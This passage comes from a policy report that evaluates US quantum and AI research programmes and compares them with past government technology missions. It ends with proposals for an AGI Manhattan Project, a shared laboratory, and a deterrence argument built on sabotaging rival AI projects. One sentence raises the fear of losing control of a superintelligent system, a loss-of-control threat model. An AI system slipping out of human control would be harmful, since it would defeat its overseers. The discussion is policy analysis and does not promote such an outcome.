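Most of the recommendations called for more support. The committee wanted Congress to renew and expand the Act, provide all the authorised money, allow more centres and create new programmes to fund partnerships led by industry. Its members included people from IBM, Intel, Microsoft and smaller quantum companies. The government's co-chair when the review came out was Charles Tahan, Gretchen Campbell's predecessor as director of the Coordination Office. The committee's makeup helps explain why it favoured expansion, though it doesn't make the recommendations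 wrong.

Some of the committee's advice was specific enough to check later. It asked the Department of Commerce to analyse risks in the quantum supply chain, and the White House ordered such an analysis three years later. It also told agencies to reassess security restrictions often, so that these did not limit research more than necessary. It asked NSF to lead a full study of the quantum workforce every two years, but NSF has since funded only one study, on a narrower question.

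### Papers, patents and people

DOE's figures for its five quantum centres mostly cover hiring and training. In *Assessing U.S. Leadership in Quantum Science and Technology*, Crowder (2026) told the House Science Committee that the centres had hired more than 300 scientists and more than 600 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and had trained more than 2,500 people from outside the centres.

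These training counts depend on who is included. Berkeley Lab's *National Quantum Information Science Research Centers Celebrate 4 Year Milestone* (2024) reported more than 1,000 students and early-career researchers after four years. Less than a year later, Gil cited 2,500. DOE probably counted a wider group the second time, though the centres may also have trained many more people in that year. Neither figure shows how long the training lasted, so a student at a one-week summer school could count the same as one who spent a year in a laboratory.

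It is unclear how many papers, patents and companies the five centres have produced in total. The best available figures are for the Quantum Systems Accelerator, which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads. Berkeley Lab says the centre's work led to more than a dozen patents in its first five years, and that five of the centre's lead researchers have co-founded quantum companies. About 150 graduate students and 100 postdoctoral researchers work with the centre each year. The centre also built simulators with more than 200 atoms, which it says was a first.

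In NSF's testimony to the same hearing, *Assessing U.S. Leadership in Quantum Science and Technology*, Gonzalez (2026) reported that the agency's five quantum institutes had published more than 820 peer-reviewed papers since 2020. One institute turned a protein from living cells into a working qubit, which could eventually help doctors study diseases such as Alzheimer's. NSF planned to give the institutes $125 million over five years, or about $150,000 per paper. That figure is not very useful, because the money also trained students and many of the papers probably had other funders.

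| Programme | Reported output |
|---|---|
| DOE's five quantum centres | More than 900 scientists, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers hired; more than 2,500 outsiders trained |
| Quantum Systems Accelerator, one of the five | More than a dozen patents; five lead researchers who co-founded companies |
| NSF's five quantum institutes | More than 820 papers; about 800 students and postdoctoral researchers involved |
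| All NSF quantum research | About 1,600 current projects; more than 2,000 faculty members |
| NAIRR pilot | About 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years |
| AI institute at the University of Colorado Boulder | Tools and materials that benefited more than 6,000 pupils and educators |

NSF also says that the number of faculty and students on its quantum projects has roughly doubled since the initiative began. But the number of graduate students is unclear, because Gonzalez's testimony gives more than 2,500 as the number that NSF's 1,600 quantum projects train and, elsewhere, more than 4,000 as the number they involve. The larger number may include students whom the projects do not directly pay.

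The AI figures have the same limits. NAIRR's count shows that researchers wanted computing power and got some, but not whether they made discoveries they would otherwise have missed. The Colorado institute's count does not show whether pupils learned more. NSF could find out by giving the tools to some schools a year earlier than others and comparing test results. It is unclear whether NSF has published an evaluation of NAIRR or of the AI institutes as a group.

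The Department of Energy had scientists review its quantum centres' plans before renewing all five in 2025. Such a review is better evidence than a count of trainees, because experts can recognise an important result. But if the review was a serious test, it is a little surprising that every centre passed. Publishing the reviewers' assessments, with confidential details removed, would help outsiders judge how rigorous the review was.

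### How many quantum workers are there?

Federal officials agree that the country has too few quantum workers. James Kushmerick of NIST told the January 2026 hearing that "we are in a workforce shortage – plain and simple", according to the government technology site MeriTalk. SCQIS had reached the same conclusion in its 2022 workforce plan, which used an industry survey, online job boards and anecdotes. The plan called this evidence "useful, if incomplete".

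The main difficulty in measuring the quantum workforce is deciding whom to count. GAO gives the example of a mechanical engineer who works on support systems for quantum research but has no training in quantum science. If such people count, the workforce is much larger, and employers can fill some vacancies from other industries. Job advertisements do not provide a clear definition, because their requirements range from a doctorate in quantum physics to a single course or general laboratory skills.

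Measuring the results of training is no easier. An agency could count doctoral theses on quantum subjects, but it would have to decide whether a thesis on superconducting materials belonged to quantum information science or ordinary physics. It could also count training programmes, but having more programmes would not prove that graduates had the skills employers need.

To get better evidence on the quantum workforce, Congress required NSF in the CHIPS and Science Act to arrange a National Academies study by February 2023. The study was to define a qualified quantum worker, estimate the size of the workforce and assess future trends. NSF has not arranged it. NSF officials told GAO that Congress had not provided enough money for all the studies it required, and that this one needed preliminary work first.

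NSF instead paid the Rochester Institute of Technology and the University of Colorado Boulder (CU Boulder) for a three-year joint study, due to finish by August 2026. CU Boulder says the team held 42 interviews with managers and employees at 23 American companies in 2025. The team also surveyed university teaching and found about 8,500 courses related to quantum information science, according to Gonzalez.

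The study is most useful on what quantum jobs involve. *Profiles of Roles in the Quantum Industry* (El-Adawy, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2026) describes jobs ranging from senior scientists to engineers who install equipment at customers' sites. A college could use these profiles to decide whether its students need more practice with lasers or with electronics. The team's latest article, *Experimental skills for undergraduate career preparation in quantum information science and engineering* (El-Adawy, Pina and colleagues, 2026), came out on 12 August. It is unclear whether the whole study is finished.

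Interviews at 23 companies cannot show how many quantum workers the country has or will need. The sample may also overrepresent Colorado, since 18 of the 42 interviews were with companies that have a presence there. NSF officials told GAO that the study will not fully replace the one Congress required, though it could help prepare for it.

Nobody has measured the quantum workforce shortage well. Employers and agencies both have reasons to report a shortage, since it supports the case for more training money and easier visas. Better evidence would be how long quantum companies take to fill a post and whether their pay is rising faster than pay for similar engineers. The June 2026 order asks the Department of Labor and NSF to define and track quantum jobs, which would make such a comparison possible.

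### Would it have happened anyway?

Crowder told Congress that the growth of the American quantum industry was evidence that federal investment had worked. The industry has grown, but much of the research behind today's companies is older than the initiative. Gonzalez traces IonQ to a 2001 NSF award and QuEra, which builds neutral-atom machines, to one from 2002. A 2007 award helped develop a type of superconducting qubit that IBM, Google and Rigetti now use, and led to a start-up that D-Wave recently bought for more than $500 million.

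These are good examples of basic research producing useful results, and Gonzalez presents them as part of NSF's longer history. They support the case for public funding of quantum physics, but they aren't evidence that the 2018 Act worked, because NSF made the awards at least 11 years earlier. They also suggest that it may be too soon to expect the initiative's largest commercial results.

Private investment grew during the same period. Venture capital firms put $2.6 billion into quantum companies worldwide in 2024, according to QED-C's *Quantum Industry 2025* (2025). The figure for 2025 was $4.9 billion, according to *A banner year for quantum* from SRI, the research institute that manages QED-C. SRI calls this a 192% increase, but the increase between the two totals is about 88%. The 192% may be the new total as a percentage of the old one.

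US federal spending on quantum research has been roughly flat since 2022, so the jump in investment in 2025 did not follow a recent rise in that spending. Investors may have been responding to earlier government-funded research, to progress inside companies or to general enthusiasm for new technology after the AI boom. A government may also spend more on quantum technology because it sees investors taking an interest.

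Other governments were spending more too. SRI says public commitments to quantum technology worldwide rose by $12.7 billion in 2025. Foreign programmes report results similar to the American ones. The EU's Quantum Flagship counted 25 start-ups and 105 patents from its first three years, according to Physics World's *Europe is at the forefront of quantum based technologies says report*. Scientists publish with colleagues abroad and companies sell across borders, so an American company might owe part of its success to a European grant.

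Some of the counts could rise without any new activity. If a DOE centre hires a physicist from a university, its staff grows, but the country has no more scientists than before. Researchers can also relabel their work when a fashionable subject attracts funding. Gonzalez notes that most of NSF's early projects in the field "did not carry the 'QIS' label at the time", although they used the same physics. A doubling of quantum projects could therefore include some that NSF would once have listed under physics or materials science.

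The best available comparison would be between applicants who narrowly won funding and those who narrowly lost, because the two groups were nearly equal when they applied and the money is the main difference between them. Suppose an agency funds every team whose proposal scores at least 80 out of 100. Five years later, the average winner has published 20 papers and the average loser eight, but much of that gap probably exists because better teams won. If teams that scored 80 to 82 averaged 14 papers and those that scored 77 to 79 averaged 11, the grant probably added about three.

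This method needs many applicants near the cut-off, so it would not work for DOE's five quantum centres. It suits NSF's ordinary quantum grants and the first phase of the Genesis competition much better. It could also work for NAIRR if NSF has to turn down many reasonable requests for computing time. The agencies have the scores, but they usually keep rejected proposals confidential, so they would have to do the analysis themselves or give trusted researchers access.

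Evaluators would still have to allow for the fact that officials sometimes pick a lower-scoring proposal to balance the types of research they support. A team that loses at NSF may win money from DOE instead, which would make the NSF grant seem less valuable than it was. The results would also apply mainly to borderline proposals. A grant might do more for an outstanding team, or less if that team could easily have found another funder.

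This method also could not measure the effect of the NQI as a whole, because the Act may have affected both winners and losers, for example by persuading students to enter the field. Evaluators could make a rougher estimate by comparing quantum research with neighbouring areas of physics before and after 2018, classifying projects by their content rather than their labels. They would still have to separate the Act's effects from those of the private boom and the foreign programmes that began around the same time, and they may never be able to do so precisely.

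## When do government technology missions succeed, and does AI fit the pattern?

The quantum and AI programmes may be too recent for anyone to measure their full effects, but economists have had decades to study earlier American missions. The best evidence concerns research during the Second World War, the race to the Moon and a consortium of chip companies that the government helped to fund from 1987. The wartime effort and the Moon programme both reached famous technical goals, but their wider economic benefits seem to have differed greatly. Quantum computing resembles these missions more than AI does, although some narrower AI projects would also fit well.

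### Concentrating money or spreading skills

Ergas's *Does Technology Policy Matter?* grouped seven rich countries by the main aim of their technology policy. The United States, Britain and France were "mission-oriented": they concentrated public money on a few radical technologies, mostly for defence. Germany, Switzerland and Sweden were "diffusion-oriented" and tried to spread technical skills throughout industry. Japan did both. A mission might pay one large company to develop a new fighter aircraft, while a diffusion policy might train workers at a thousand small manufacturers to use a better machine tool.

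Ergas asked whether missions had produced what they promised, kept to their original time and cost, and met their commercial aims. No country did very well. He thought success depended on three things. The agency in charge needs enough expertise, money and independence. Its suppliers need incentives, penalties and room to try different designs. And the agency has to stop expanding once it has done its job. Some French agencies succeeded at one mission and then invented others they were badly equipped to carry out, which Ergas called the "Frankenstein" effect. In Britain, officials tended to divide work fairly among a club of suppliers, so no supplier got enough money or had much reason to move first.

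Even in the United States, few products of mission research went straight into commercial use. Indirect benefits, such as better-trained engineers, were more common there than in Britain or France, partly because American agencies used more suppliers and published more of their results. According to its abstract, *Does Technology Policy Matter?* (1986) concludes that the key problem is getting new ideas widely used, rather than producing them.

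### Is Apollo a good model?

The economist Mariana Mazzucato, the best-known advocate of missions, argues in *Mission-oriented innovation policies* that governments should choose a direction for innovation instead of only correcting market failures. She wants them to support any organisation willing to work on a problem, rather than pick a favoured company or industry. The Moon landing, for example, needed advances in textiles and nutrition as well as aeronautics. A mission could also attract private money, because companies may invest more if they expect it to create a new market. But she thinks a mission must be well defined, divide responsibilities clearly and include enough projects that some can fail.

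The economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could reach the Moon could not fix its slums. In Mazzucato's summary, he thought politics was partly to blame, but that the main reason was that technology alone could not solve such problems. Nelson later took up the question of missions with two colleagues. Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012), in *Public R&D and social challenges*, describe several ways in which Apollo and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, differed from most problems that governments now face:

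- Each aimed at one technical capability and ended once it had achieved it.
- The government agency that paid for the technology was also its user.
- The federal government provided all the research money.
- The new technology did not have to replace one that already had users and powerful supporters.

A cleaner heating system meets none of these conditions, because millions of households must decide to buy it and gas companies may oppose it. Foray and colleagues still support missions, but they want long-term programmes that back competing approaches and share results widely. Mazzucato agrees that modern missions need many participants and changes in regulation, so the two sides are closer than their views of Apollo suggest. In *Mission-oriented innovation or mission-enabled innovation?*, ITIF's founder, Atkinson, is more hostile and calls missions the latest fad in innovation policy.

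### Wartime research

During the Second World War, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) signed more than 2,200 research contracts worth about $7.4 billion in today's money. To study what followed, the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat compared patents before and after the war, in the United States and abroad, and in American counties that received more or less of the money. The National Bureau of Economic Research summarised their early results in *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020).

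By 1970, American patenting in the technologies that OSRD had supported was more than 50% higher than in Britain and France. Within the United States, patenting in the most heavily funded counties and technologies surged during the war, fell when it ended and then grew for decades. Places with twice as many OSRD patents in the 1940s had 60 to 65% more jobs in communications and electronics manufacturing in the 1970s.

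The growth was concentrated in counties already strong in the same technologies, so the programme seems to have strengthened existing centres rather than created new ones. Some growth may also have come at the expense of other places. The comparison with Britain and France helps account for that possibility, but it introduces another problem because the war did far more damage to their economies.

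OSRD's methods may be more useful to today's officials than its totals. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) explains that the armed forces helped choose the problems and that OSRD sent scientists to the battlefield to see them. OSRD also supported rival solutions when nobody knew which would work. The atomic programme tried five ways of separating uranium and later cut them to three.

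Penicillin shows the value of this approach. Officials expected synthetic penicillin to be cheaper and easier to make than penicillin from mould, but they supported work on both. The chemistry proved too hard. Monthly output from mould, however, rose from 117.5 billion units in June 1944 to nearly 650 billion a year later, enough to treat about 650,000 patients, and the cost of treating a patient fell from about $200 to less than $10. But the parallel effort may also have slowed production, because companies had less reason to build mould plants that a synthetic drug might soon make worthless.

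### The space race

NASA was likely to hire companies that were already good at what it needed, so their growth does not prove that NASA's money helped them. To get around this problem, Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme to list the technologies that space travel required, then searched American patents from before 1958 to find the counties and industries already working on them. If a county's electronics companies had patented guidance equipment before the space race, for example, they were well placed to win contracts whether or not they were about to grow anyway.

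The economists followed manufacturing in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992. Industries that were well placed for space work grew 35 to 50% more than others in measures such as employment and output, according to the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), an interview with both authors. But other industries in the same counties did not benefit, and the space companies grew without becoming much more productive. Each dollar of NASA spending added only about 30 cents to local output. The typical figure for government spending is 60 to 80 cents, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works.

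Kantor's explanation is that the Moon programme mostly combined existing ideas and developed them faster. Whalley adds that people should judge a mission by how much they value its goal, not by the hope that its benefits will spread everywhere. That standard would make it harder to defend a disappointing quantum computer by pointing to the jobs it created.

The study could miss important benefits. Its 2023 version, Kantor and Whalley's *Moonshot*, notes that it leaves out NASA's spending at universities and at NASA's own research centres, as well as any effects abroad or outside manufacturing. If satellites made shipping safer or weather forecasts better, the study would not count most of that benefit.

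The wartime and space results may be compatible. Gross and Sampat counted patents and jobs, whereas Kantor and Whalley also estimated output per dollar and productivity. A programme can build an industry in one place without being a good investment for the country. OSRD also worked on dozens of problems, some in young fields such as electronics, which may have given other companies more to build on.

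### SEMATECH

In 1987 and 1988, 14 American chip companies formed SEMATECH, a research consortium meant to help them compete with Japan. The Department of Defense paid about $100 million a year, half of the consortium's budget. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* credits SEMATECH with helping to revive the American industry, though it is harder to show what the public money achieved. Congress later used SEMATECH as a model for a national semiconductor centre.

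Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High Tech R&D Subsidies*, tested whether SEMATECH committed companies to research that also helped their competitors, which should have raised their total research spending, or let them share work that each would otherwise have done alone, which should have lowered it. They found that members cut research spending by about $300 million a year. They took this as support for the sharing explanation and argued that sharing did not justify a subsidy.

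Lower spending can be a good result, however. If 14 companies each planned to spend $10 million testing the same material, they could learn just as much from one shared test costing $10 million. Total research spending would fall by $130 million, and the companies could spend the savings on something else.

Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, also found errors in the earlier study. They could reproduce one of its two main estimates, but the other was 100 times too large. Of the 71 companies in its sample, 12 did not make or design chips. Flamm and Wang added companies and five years of data. Their own estimates tend to suggest that members reduced their research spending somewhat, but are too imprecise to settle the question.

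The best evidence in SEMATECH's favour is that its members contributed more after the subsidy ended in 1996 than they had before. They evidently found it useful, but they might have paid for much of it themselves from the beginning even without the subsidy.

### Does quantum computing fit? Does AI?

These studies measure what a few missions achieved but don't show which features made them work. The conditions below come mainly from case histories and from comparisons by Ergas and by Foray and colleagues, so they are informed judgements rather than tested rules. Successful missions also attract more attention than failed ones.

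| Condition | Quantum computing | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A goal that outsiders can check | DOE wants at least 100 logical qubits by 2028 | Genesis has 33 challenges and an undefined promise to double productivity |
| A committed government user | DOE's scientists would use the machine; few other buyers so far | Government is one customer among many |
| Steady money | About $1 billion a year since 2022 | Federal support varies; companies spend far more |
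| Competing designs | DARPA and Commerce back several types of qubit | Companies already compete |
| Enough basic knowledge | Error correction works on a small scale | Systems work, but developers cannot fully predict their behaviour |
| A natural end | A working machine, though the wider initiative has no end point | None for AI as a whole |

Quantum computing has a clearer goal than AI, but it may be the wrong kind. Foray and colleagues summarise a study of public purchasing that found buyers usually do better to specify what a product must do than how its maker should build it. For a quantum computer, that would mean setting scientific benchmarks, which DOE has yet to publish, instead of a number of qubits. The same review describes a prize for fuel-efficient cars whose organisers changed the winning criteria several times. DOE's competition could have similar trouble, since DOE has already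 lowered its minimum number of logical qubits.

The shortage of buyers is a bigger weakness. The wartime military wanted thousands of radar sets and could change its procedures to use them. DOE may want only a few quantum computers. That could be enough for a scientific mission but not to sustain an industry, so companies will also need customers for whom solving a problem is worth the price of the machine.

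Quantum research does better on stability of funding, which matters because companies are reluctant to invest if they think a public programme will soon end. That problem has long affected American energy research. DARPA's three-stage assessment of competing designs resembles the atomic programme, which dropped weaker methods as evidence accumulated. As with penicillin, though, a supplier may hesitate to build a factory for one type of qubit while the government also supports other types.

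AI as a whole is a poor fit for a government technology mission. It has too many uses for one goal to cover, and a subsidy for a better chatbot would probably pay for work that a company would have done anyway.

Narrower AI missions could work. Prometheus, the Genesis project on nuclear reactors, has a target that engineers can check. A programme to develop reliable tests for dangerous AI abilities would have an obvious user in government. Companies might share the cost, as the SEMATECH members did, because they would all benefit from trusted tests and have little to gain by keeping them secret. The programme would still need someone to define what counts as reliable.

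Other AI programmes are closer to what Ergas called diffusion. NAIRR's success, for example, depends on how many researchers learn to use existing models and computers well, not on one breakthrough. Moving the country to post-quantum cryptography is also mostly a diffusion problem, since the new methods already exist.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a much more ambitious proposal. According to MeriTalk, its top recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every area of thought. Leading AI companies would receive long-term contracts and funding, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*.

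Supporters argue that the first country to master such a technology could shift the global balance of power. They add that a government programme might protect secrets better and build power plants faster than private companies. Axios (2025) reported that there was broad support in both parties for competing with China, while Congress and the administration had little interest in regulating AI. Critics replied that the commission had offered little evidence that China was running a similar crash programme.

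The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weak in other ways. A bomb test has a clear result, but experts could argue for years about whether an AI system had matched people in every area. The wartime government was the only buyer of atomic bombs, whereas AI companies expect to sell AGI to almost everyone. Those companies are already trying to build it with their own money, so a government programme might add less to the effort than its budget suggested.

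Secrecy would also have drawbacks. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes wartime orders that kept more than half of the patents in some fields secret. The orders hid sensitive technology, but they also drove companies that were not government suppliers out of those fields and made it harder for others to build on the inventions. A secret AGI project would make it harder for outside researchers to find dangerous faults in the system.

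### Would rivals allow it?

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an American AGI project could provoke an attack. In their view, if one country seemed close to AI far more capable than people, its rivals would fear that it would either dominate them or lose control of the system. The rivals would then have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could start with spying and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres, which are too large to hide easily.

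"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that this threat could discourage every major power from trying to win outright. It calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper supports continued US competition and recommends making more chips at home, using AI in the armed forces and keeping dangerous systems away from terrorists.

Whether this would keep the peace depends on what rivals can see and do. A government can detect a missile launch, but it may not know that a company has found a much better training method. Developers could spread their work over many data centres, and an attack might only delay them. The threat would not deter anyone if leaders doubted that sabotage would work, but if they were too confident in it, they might start a war over a false alarm. American companies are already racing, which also weakens the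 argument against a state project, because China might not feel much safer if Washington stayed out.

### A shared laboratory

Some researchers would rather have countries build advanced AI together. Many of them cite CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members share the cost of its particle accelerators. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter version, in which a multinational consortium would develop the most advanced AI and its members would ban such work everywhere else.

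A shared laboratory would give rivals less reason to sabotage it, since they would also get the results. But CERN does research that few companies want to do, while an AI laboratory would have to compete with companies for staff and chips. It might fall behind unless governments banned private work. To enforce a ban, they would need a way to check that nobody was cheating, and the United States and China would both have to accept the same limits. Such an agreement seems a long way off, since even in quantum research, the Senate's reauthorisation bill would restrict joint projects with China.

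A laboratory that only studied safety and developed tests would be easier to agree on, though it could not stop a dangerous race by itself. It would not need the largest computers or a ban on private work, and countries could share many of its methods without giving away their best models.

As of December 2026, there was no sign that Congress had set up the commission's AGI project or that the major powers had agreed to a shared laboratory. The Genesis Mission applies AI to science and relies on companies for much of its technology, so it is not a substitute for the AGI project. Both sides of the dispute in Washington over whether safety tests should be voluntary or mandatory assume that companies will keep developing the most advanced systems.
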